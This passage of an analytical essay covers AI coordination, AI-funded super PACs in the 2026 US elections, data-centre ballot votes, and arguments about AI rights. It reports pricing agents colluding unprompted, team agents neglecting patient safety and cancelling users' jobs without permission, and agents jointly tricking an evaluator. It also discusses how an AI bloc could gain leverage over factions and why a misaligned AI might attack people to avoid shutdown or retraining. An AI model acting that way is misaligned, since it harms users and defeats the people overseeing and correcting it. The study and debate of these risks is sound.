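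The theory is still far from practice. A large language model is billions of numbers, and nobody can prove from them how it will behave. Even short programs are hard to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's code, but reading that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models have since made some progress. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that read an opponent's code and adapted to it.

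Two AI systems could avoid having to read each other's weights by putting money under the control of a short program that both can check. But people can do this too, and Duclaux and colleagues note that company bylaws and national constitutions can also serve as visible commitments. The main advantage of AI systems here would be speed, since they might write and check such commitments faster than a legislature could.

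### Do models favour each other's work?

AI systems might also benefit one another without any agreement, by preferring what other AI systems produce. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for such a preference. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had the models write their own versions. A model then chose between the human and AI versions of each item twice, with their order swapped the second time. To check whether the AI versions were just better, the researchers also asked 13 human assistants to choose without knowing who had written what.

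The table shows how often humans and models chose the AI version.

| Item | GPT-4's text: humans | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: humans | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is widest for products, where humans mostly preferred the human-written text and models mostly preferred the AI-written text. The human figures are rough because only about six people judged each type of item. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

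The results don't show that models recognise AI authors and side with them. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, points out that nobody told the models who had written the texts, so they may have been responding to something else, such as style. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the choices to see whether each model had a special preference for its own writing. On average, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the chooser's general habits, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data would very probably have revealed a preference of five points. An older, smaller set of results from another experiment does suggest self-preference, but in that experiment a model's own text also tended to repeat what the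 model already believed.

A shared taste for AI-written text is a weak basis for an alliance, since it gives a model no reason to make sacrifices for another model. It could still affect where a lot of money goes. If companies let AI agents choose their suppliers, a plumber who writes his own advertisements may lose work to one who pays for an AI system to write them. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of avoiding this disadvantage a "gate tax". A plumber who pays it becomes a customer of the AI industry, which gives him a small stake in the industry's survival.

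### Agents that set prices

Price-fixing is a more direct test of cooperation, because sellers gain by keeping prices high together, but each can gain more by undercutting the rest. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an influential experiment by Fish and colleagues in which language models set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The models apparently avoided price cuts partly because they predicted that rivals would retaliate.

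Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied markets with four sellers, using inexpensive models from four providers. The models could not communicate and were told only to maximise long-run profit. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller earns about 0.08 per period. If all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, each earns 0.20. A seller that then cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and reduces each of the others' profits to 0.08.

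Over 200 periods, four Claude sellers in the same market captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing. Gemini sellers captured 72% and DeepSeek sellers 24% in their own single-model markets. GPT sellers captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away. Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from their models' results in single-model markets, because Gemini started with high prices and the others followed. Only the market with one seller from each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

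*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that other differences between agents matter more. Two agents instructed to value long-run profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was only 10% when one agent valued mainly immediate profit, and 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the larger one led and the smaller one followed. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. Olson's argument that small groups cooperate more easily seems to apply to AI agents as well.

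All of these agents were making money for the firms they represented, so the results are evidence about AI-run businesses with human owners. They show that AI systems can sustain profitable cooperation without exchanging messages. But holding a price steady is an easy form of cooperation, since every seller can immediately see what the others have charged. A plan to resist regulators would require agents to divide up tasks and trust one another about things they couldn't observe.

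### Teams of agents

Agents do much worse when they have to divide up work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so in a test group of 100, treating just the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445.

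Teams favored savings much more than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6. For two less capable models, it was only about 5 points (Opus 4.1) and about 1 point (Sonnet 4.6). But across all the tasks, more capable models did not consistently have larger gaps.

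Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own part of the program, seldom checked what the whole system did to patients, and often ignored or explained away harm they noticed. This differs from free riding, because none of them had anything to gain by leaving the work to others. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone helped most.

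The agents in that study at least shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user, with the users competing for a scarce resource. In one of its four settings, agents working for researchers shared an overnight budget that was too small to run all the researchers' AI jobs. A single agent serving every user achieved 64% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 32% with Sonnet 5. Teams with one agent per user achieved 30% and 12%, even though the agents could message each other.

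As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Letting agents message each other could also make results worse. In a simulated clinic where patients' agents competed for urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams got a satisfactory result for 81.0% of patients without messaging and 69.5% with it.

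These experiments count against the idea that AI systems coordinate easily just because they are AI systems. They don't show that people would have done better, because neither study included human teams. The failures were fairly easy to fix. In the budget setting, teams with a leader did better at every size. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent. AI systems trying to cooperate could presumably appoint a leader too.

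Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of recent incidents involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Olson would not expect self-interested members of a large group to make such sacrifices, but an agent with no stake in its own survival may make them easily.

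### Many developers and many owners

AI systems in late 2026 come from many developers and act for millions of people and firms, so they seem unlikely to act together. The same variety makes them harder to restrict. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, customers could still use models from its competitors. A government would have to act against every developer to restrict all such systems.

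Having many systems also gives human factions more chances to recruit AI allies against each other, as the reader who commented on Ngo's 2020 essay expected. Imagine two rival factions that each control 40% of a country's resources, and a bloc of AI systems with its own goals that controls the other 20%. Together, the factions could easily contain the AI bloc. But if they are fighting each other, either can win with the bloc's help, and each may offer it legal rights or computing power to keep it from joining the other side. The bloc can gain a great deal of influence this way without being strong enough to defeat both factions.

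The East India Company took control of Bengal in much this way. In 1757 it conspired with Mir Jafar, a commander in the army of Bengal's ruler, and with powerful local bankers. The ruler lost the battle of Plassey after Mir Jafar's troops held back, and the Company put Mir Jafar on the throne, then replaced him three years later. A human faction that relied on AI systems to defeat its rivals could likewise end up unable to refuse those systems' demands.

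If the AI bloc consists of two systems that each control 10% and serve opposing factions, neither can decide the outcome. AI systems already work for people with conflicting interests, and AI companies have funded opposite sides in elections. A tax authority can use an AI system to look for money that a company's AI system has hidden, and an insurer can use one to check the claims that a hospital's system submits. Such checks would help restrain AI systems with goals of their own, as long as the systems doing the checking stayed loyal to the people they worked for.

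Lee's results suggest that choosing a checker from a different developer doesn't guarantee its independence, since models from different companies can collude without exchanging messages. Žatuchin's results suggest that such models may also share preferences, and perhaps blind spots. Giving the checker a different goal and different information probably helps more. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, a difference in either one more than halved the price increase. An authority can do this even if only a few good models are available.

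### Could people copy whatever a misaligned AI does?

Christiano described the gradual loss of human influence in *What failure looks like*, and later the same year he set out a reason for hope in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He considers the claim that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain lasting influence, a similarly sized group of humans could use a matching strategy to gain about as much. The name comes from a proof about certain board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in these games, because the first player could use it instead.

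Suppose people own 90% of all resources and misaligned AI systems own 10%. If the misaligned systems find an investment that returns 20% a year, people with aligned AI of equal ability can make the same kind of investment, so the shares stay at 90% and 10%. People don't need to know what they ultimately want, as long as they acquire things useful for almost any purpose, such as money and computing power. On this view, misaligned AI systems may coordinate very well and still not take over, because the AI systems that work for people can coordinate just as well.

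Christiano gives many ways this could fail. Most obviously, people might not be able to build aligned AI that is as capable as misaligned AI. People also have weaknesses that their AI systems can't remove. They need food and clean air, and a persuasive AI could talk them into bad decisions. A misaligned AI might also threaten destruction that people mind and it doesn't, in which case people couldn't deter it by threatening the same destruction.

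People may also care less about the distant future than a misaligned AI does, and so spend resources that it would invest. Christiano thought this would give such an AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument. Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still deprive humanity of much of the future's potential value. Christiano added that some people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

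Wei Dai mainly objected that an AI system that defers to its user will inherit the user's mistakes. If a misaligned AI follows a subtle strategy that the user can't understand, the user may never approve copying that strategy. Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI that acts on what its user would want after careful thought, such as staying in control of a company and its profits. The difficulty is then working out what the user would want, which people often don't know themselves.

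Existing interests with weaker AI or none have little reason to be reassured by this argument. In the example above, suppose the misaligned systems' resources grow by 20% a year while people's grow by only 10%, because their AI is less capable. The misaligned systems catch up after about 25 years. If people have no AI and their resources grow by 2% a year, the systems catch up in less than 14. Even if humanity as a whole keeps its share, most of that share could belong to the owners of the best AI systems, and a translators' association with no AI of its own would lose influence to them.

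Better access to AI would help such groups compete and would help them negotiate with one another, but it would also make them depend on the companies they might want to restrict. The strategy-stealing argument concerns open competition for resources, but a government has other means. It can freeze an AI system's bank account or cut the power to its data centre without earning higher returns than the system does. For a group without good AI, the law may be more useful than any strategy it could copy, as long as the officials who enforce the law don't depend on the same AI systems.

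## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected a Congress that may pass the country's first broad AI law. Two networks of AI companies, executives and investors together spent more than $100 million on the campaigns. Both networks are AI-based interest groups that people fund and run. The elections were the first big test of whether the AI industry's money can beat a scattered public, but the test was messy because the two networks wanted opposite things.

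### The two networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs founded in August 2025, wants light national rules in place of differing state laws. Its largest funders are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. One arm, Think Big, supports Democrats and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. A related nonprofit can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). OpenAI stresses that the network is independent, though the company's policy chief reportedly helped conceive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

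Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched Public First a few months later to oppose it. They want stricter oversight of AI. Their network centres on a nonprofit, Public First Action, which passes money to three super PACs and does not have to name its donors.

News reports disagree about how much of this money came from Anthropic. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Anthropic (2026). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported the group's total in June, before the second gift. Scripps News later reported that half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, which seems to count both gifts but use the June total. If the second gift is added to that total, the nonprofit had raised at least $100 million and Anthropic's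 share was at most 40%.

Anthropic says neither gift can be used to influence any candidate's election. Other donors paid for the election work, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million of his own money. But a restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly, by paying for things the nonprofit would otherwise have bought with unrestricted money. In the second quarter of 2026, the nonprofit sent nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

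### The crypto industry's example

Leading the Future took its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). They spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter, who lost California's Democratic Senate primary, and $40 million helping a Republican unseat Sherrod Brown, the crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee. Their advertisements focused on issues likely to move voters, which seldom included crypto.

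Politicians who had never been attacked also became worried. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that wants tougher AI rules, said in early 2026 that members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model". Leading the Future started with about $100 million, which could have paid for about a dozen campaigns on the scale of its largest one. To influence a Congress of 535 members, it needed those it didn't target to fear that it might target them later.

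Both AI networks copied Fairshake's style of advertising. Public First's advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, quoted President Trump's praise of her. Leading the Future's advertisement for Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, praised her for standing up to drug companies. Neither network told voters in these advertisements what it wanted from Congress, so the candidates' victories are weak evidence of what voters think of AI policy.

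The comparison with crypto had two weaknesses. First, Fairshake had no rich opponent from within its own industry, whereas Leading the Future soon had Public First. Second, Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Fairshake defended a product few Americans own, while the AI industry was facing public anger.

### Spending and results

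The fullest count after the election is a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit carried.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Public First supplied its own spending figure, and two of the races that Leading the Future had entered were still undecided.

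Other totals differ mainly because they measure different things. Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million, but some of that money may not have been paid or spent. CNBC's lower figure of about $78.5 million for both sides comes from official filings up to 20 October and covers only federal candidates, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. It therefore leaves out the last two weeks of the campaign and state races such as the one for governor of Florida, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million.

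These totals exclude the more than $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the elections. Musk owns an AI business, but his companies also make cars and rockets, so it is hard to say how much of this was AI money. About $224 million of his spending went to Republicans in Texas, where Democrats then won nearly every statewide race, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*.

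The win rates in the table are a poor guide to what the money achieved. Suppose one group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97% chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50% chance, and its money makes no difference to any of them. It can expect about 43 winners out of 48. A second group backs 17 candidates who each have a 50% chance and raises each one's chance to 60%. It can expect only about 10 winners out of 17, a much lower win rate, even though its money gained 1.7 seats on average and the first group's gained none.

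These numbers are invented, but they resemble what happened. In the Texas primaries in March, Leading the Future spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann. Both had Trump's endorsement and won outright. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* contrasts them with Public First's three Texas candidates, who all went to run-offs. According to HR News's summary of an analysis by The Intercept, the two networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Fairshake's win rate in 2024 was also 85%. It won 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000, but 12 of those victories were in battleground seats.

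Spending in a safe seat can still help an interest group. Where one party always wins, its primary decides who goes to Congress, and few people vote in primaries. In Montana, American Mission spent $877,000 on advertisements for Aaron Flint, who beat Al Olszewski by 30 points in the Republican primary but then lost the general election. A group may also back a sure winner in the hope that the winner will listen to it.

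However, some politicians who benefited from AI money still supported regulating AI. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds become governor-elect of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said that AI "could also destroy our kids".

### The campaign against Alex Bores

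Leading the Future's best-known victory was in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. The seat is safely Democratic, so the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. A month later, Leading the Future made Bores its first target.

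The network's first television advertisement against Bores did discuss AI, claiming that his bill would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also claimed that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him, which was inaccurate, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Later attacks were about immigration and criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities, although Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, had co-founded it. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for those authorities.

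The attacks probably helped Bores at first. Weigel noted that Bores was not close to being the frontrunner when the network singled him out, and thought the attention boosted his campaign. It also attracted groups willing to spend money supporting him. Leading the Future eventually spent about $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts the support from all super PACs that favour AI safety at $19 million.

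On 23 June Bores lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39%. The race was close enough that the $8 million of attacks may have decided it. But Lasher was the expected winner and had $10 million of support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The AI money supporting Bores was also about twice the AI money against him. Nobody can tell how Bores would have done if neither network had spent anything, since he might have remained obscure.

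The industry gained little in policy. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores and told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Two other politicians who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help.

Leading the Future also lost some support over its victory against Bores. Many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign, and Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. Olson treats an industry as a set of firms with a common interest, but an AI company also depends on staff whose politics may differ from its founders'.

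### The South Carolina Senate race

The AI super PACs made their largest general election bet in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). American Mission and Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, spent $4.8 million ($4.1 million according to Bloomberg) on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024.

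The winner, Annie Andrews, had campaigned for phone-free schools and stronger protection of children online. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports that she and Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate from Ohio, both portrayed their opponents as the faces of the data centre boom.

Carson, who leads the rival network, concluded from Graham's defeat that "being pro-data center can't help you". The result supports a weaker conclusion, that $4.8 million could not save a candidate from a landslide. Much of the money arrived in the last weeks, when Graham was already in trouble, and Republicans were losing all over the country, partly because of the war with Iran. The race therefore does not show that the money or her views on AI caused her defeat.

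### What voters told pollsters

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. But a voter can say that about many issues at once, and the answer does not distinguish fear of advanced AI from concern about high electricity bills. When the research firm Blue Rose asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

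In a CNBC poll of registered voters, as paraphrased by UA.News, 52% believed that companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules, and 32% favoured continuing without a pause. That is a large lead for a measure that would have seemed extreme a few years earlier. But because the question tied the pause to a law, some of the 52% may mainly have wanted the law. If so, they could stop supporting a pause once Congress passed even a weak law.

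Many people also like what AI does for them. An October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who holds both views may vote against a data centre but resent a law that takes away a chatbot.

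### Data centres on the ballot

The industry suffered its clearest defeats in votes on data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of those votes, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures.

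Other trackers give different totals, but no count includes more than one win for the industry. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 successful restrictions, and Bloomberg counted 43 cities. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, covers the whole year rather than one day and reports that voters had decided 47 measures by 4 November and favoured limits in 46.

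The measures varied widely in strength. Many capped a facility's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Some paused construction temporarily, for example for 180 days. Others required a public vote before a project could go ahead, or only advised officials to act. At least six places banned construction outright, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). One Kansas measure bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban.

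A 25-megawatt cap is tiny by the industry's standards. OpenAI has secured 8,000 megawatts, 320 times as much, at a single planned campus in Ohio. But state law often protects projects that already have approval, and each cap applies only in the place that adopted it, so a developer can build elsewhere. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

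The limits may benefit part of the industry. National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will face less new competition and charge higher rents. Their owners would then have a reason to defend the limits that voters imposed on new competitors.

The votes could still slow the growth of AI if enough places follow. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the next day that short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned expansion of US data centre capacity. That estimate depends more on state governments than on the 40 local measures. Texas and Georgia, where companies plan a lot of construction, elected governors who had campaigned partly on a moratorium.

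### Why towns organised more easily than the country

Citizens rather than officials first proposed more than half of the measures, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, found that people raised utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door, and he did not have to persuade them that they had a problem.

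Winning a local vote also takes far fewer people. In a town of 4,000 households, 50 volunteers who each visit 40 homes can reach half the town. Reaching half of 100 million households at the same rate would take 1.25 million volunteers. Neighbours know who has helped, so social pressure can partly serve the purpose that Olson assigned to selective incentives. A ballot measure also covers a single issue, whereas people choosing a senator are also voting on taxes, abortion and war.

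The companies also had less at stake in each place, because a developer with ten possible sites loses little if one town refuses. It has no reason to spend as much there as it would to stop a national law. Data Center Resistance, an opposition group, estimates that technology companies and their allies still outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a dramatic figure, but the companies' 40 defeats out of 41 would be remarkable even if their advantage were much smaller.

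This success may not carry over to the other dangers people see in AI. A data centre is built in a particular place, and its neighbours can block it before anyone depends on it. A town vote can't settle whether hospitals should keep enough radiologists to manage without their software, or whether a company has trained a dangerous model in another state.

Local votes can also go against the general interest. A town that refuses a data centre avoids the noise and higher bills, while the loss of computing is spread over millions of people elsewhere. If every town refuses for this reason, the country may build fewer data centres than its citizens would want. The Cato Institute accepts that communities should make these decisions but opposes a national ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders has called for since the votes.

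### What candidates may have left unsaid

An industry can lose elections and still succeed if politicians avoid subjects that might provoke it. Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

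Her own organisation's figures suggest that the attempt largely failed. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found that campaigns in 136 races for Congress or governor paid for advertisements about holding technology companies to account. Between 2020 and 2024, Democrats and their allies ran two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. The group has an interest in convincing politicians that its cause wins votes, but that interest is unlikely to account for such a large increase.

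The content of those advertisements is less reassuring for people who worry about advanced AI. Most linked technology companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and only some warned of AI's dangers. The advertisements don't show whether candidates were afraid to propose strict rules for AI developers or simply found that voters cared more about living costs. Counts also leave out any state legislator who saw the campaign against Bores and decided not to sponsor a bill like his.

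Fear of the industry seems to have faded during the year. Nathan Calvin, who works for the AI safety group Encode, said in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that Leading the Future was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the Bores race but much less of one afterwards. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. Both men favour regulation, so they have a reason to reassure politicians who fear the industry.

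A legislator who proposes strict AI rules can now expect both support and opposition from rich donors, probably in part because of Public First's money. However, the support comes largely from people who work in AI or have grown rich from it. They may back the rules that Anthropic favours, such as mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, but not a proposal to break up large AI companies, including Anthropic. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, worries that the leading companies will shape regulation to suit themselves.

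### Congress after the election

The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so the election has not yet produced any federal law. Democrats will then control the committees that can summon executives and demand documents. Leading House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits of models before release.

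These plans face the same obstacles as any change in policy. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and on the morning after the election Hashim expected the Democrats to have at most 56 seats, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. Leading the Future's Democratic arm intervened in 15 of their primaries, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* The network's money may have more influence in committee negotiations than it had in the elections.

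Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, made the same point after the results came in: "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." But Leading the Future needs those 60 votes as much as its opponents do, because its central aim is a light federal law that overrides state laws. Until one side has the votes, the state laws that the network set out to replace will remain in force, including the one Bores wrote.

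## Should AI-based groups be restricted at all?

Limits on AI may do more harm than good, although the voters who capped data centres in November 2026 and the politicians who promised new AI laws assumed the opposite. Limits might provoke conflict with AI systems, or wrong them if they turn out to have interests that matter. Both objections assume that AI systems have goals or experiences of their own, which is hypothetical or disputed. But even with today's technology, limits might protect established professions at their customers' expense or leave the best AI to a few companies and governments.

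### Could restriction start a fight?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people would be safer if some AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue. They have in mind future systems of very roughly human ability that pursue long-term goals in conflict with people's. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers can't reliably choose the goals that an AI system ends up with, so some capable systems will have goals that people don't want.
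2. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. The owner gains by switching off or retraining a system that spends computing power on its own goals, and the state would support the owner.
3. A system that can reason strategically will foresee this. It can't achieve its goal once it is off, so it has reason to disable people first, and permanently, because a partial attack would invite reprisals.
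4. People can foresee that too, which gives them another reason to strike early.

Each cell below shows the payoff to people first and to the AI second. Attacking means trying to permanently disable the other side, which for people includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | AI attacks | AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **People hold back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

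This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Only the order of the payoffs matters. That order assumes that a winner can use the loser's resources, that attacking beats defending, and that a two-sided war destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions could produce an assurance game instead.

Threats of punishment would not deter an AI that already expects its owner to delete it. A right not to be deleted might help on its own, but only under some assumptions. In one example, owners still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying and they get 3,500. The AI obeys, since rebelling would yield only 1,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, this arrangement would fail. The AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, and people would need more than 3,000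 to prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone, which adds up to more than the 3,999 available.

Contracts are more promising because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3 and can be repeated, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The AI also needs property rights, so that nobody can take what it earns, and the right to sue anyone who harms it. Delaware's draft law would not create this incentive to trade rather than attack, because the human owner of an AI-run company could take the company's profits and retrain the AI.

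### What peace through trade requires

Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but the sides still need to trust each other because attacking remains the best response to an attack. Let T be what a side would earn from lasting trade, and p its initial estimate of the probability that the other side will trade instead of attacking. Trading yields pT on average and attacking yields 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), so trading is better only if p exceeds 1,000/(T − 4,000). If the sides expect 1,667 exchanges, each must be 99.9% confident that the other will trade. The threshold falls to 50% with 2,000 exchanges and to 10% with about 4,700. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving both sides a shared expectation of peace.

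The two sides must also be patient. If each exchange is worth only a fraction d of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If d is lower, no number of exchanges is enough, although Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting because they think it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. With a discount rate of 5% a year, the two sides would have to trade more than about 80 times a year. They must also not know which exchange will be the last. If they did, each would attack just before it, or earlier if it expected the other to attack then.

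People must also still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think comparative advantage might ensure this for a long time, even if AI becomes better at everything. Suppose an AI can use an hour to do research worth $1,000 or to inspect ten machines. Each inspection costs it $100 in lost research, so it gains by paying a person $30 to do one. But this assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, an inspection costs it only 50 cents, so it would pay a person no more than that, which is too little to live on.

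Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but in both cases neither side could copy its workers or expect to stop needing the other.

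### Could AI systems outgrow the bargain?

An AI with these rights might eventually become so rich that trade with people no longer mattered to it. In the model, a successful attack is worth 5,000 however long trade has gone on. But 2,000 exchanges would create 12,000 of new wealth. A successful attacker could seize some of it, and a richer AI would be more likely to succeed. The East India Company, for example, came to rule Bengal after starting there as a trader.

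Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI able to overpower humanity might not need anything from it. They reply that the law could do little about such a system whether or not it had rights. For less powerful systems, they expect the rights to do more good than harm, partly because a court can fine an AI that has something to lose. The law could then punish fraud, violence and attempts to gain power. Much therefore depends on whether the rights would help an AI become too powerful for courts to punish. They probably would, because an AI could use its wealth to buy computing power.

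A government could try to get the benefits of trade without this danger by limiting how much an AI may own at any one time. The AI could then keep earning as long as it kept spending, but officials would have to make sure that it didn't spend the money on gaining power, which might be very hard to judge. A limit on lifetime earnings would be counterproductive, because if an AI could never earn more than 4,000 from trade, attacking would again be its best choice.

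### Could the law wrong an AI system?

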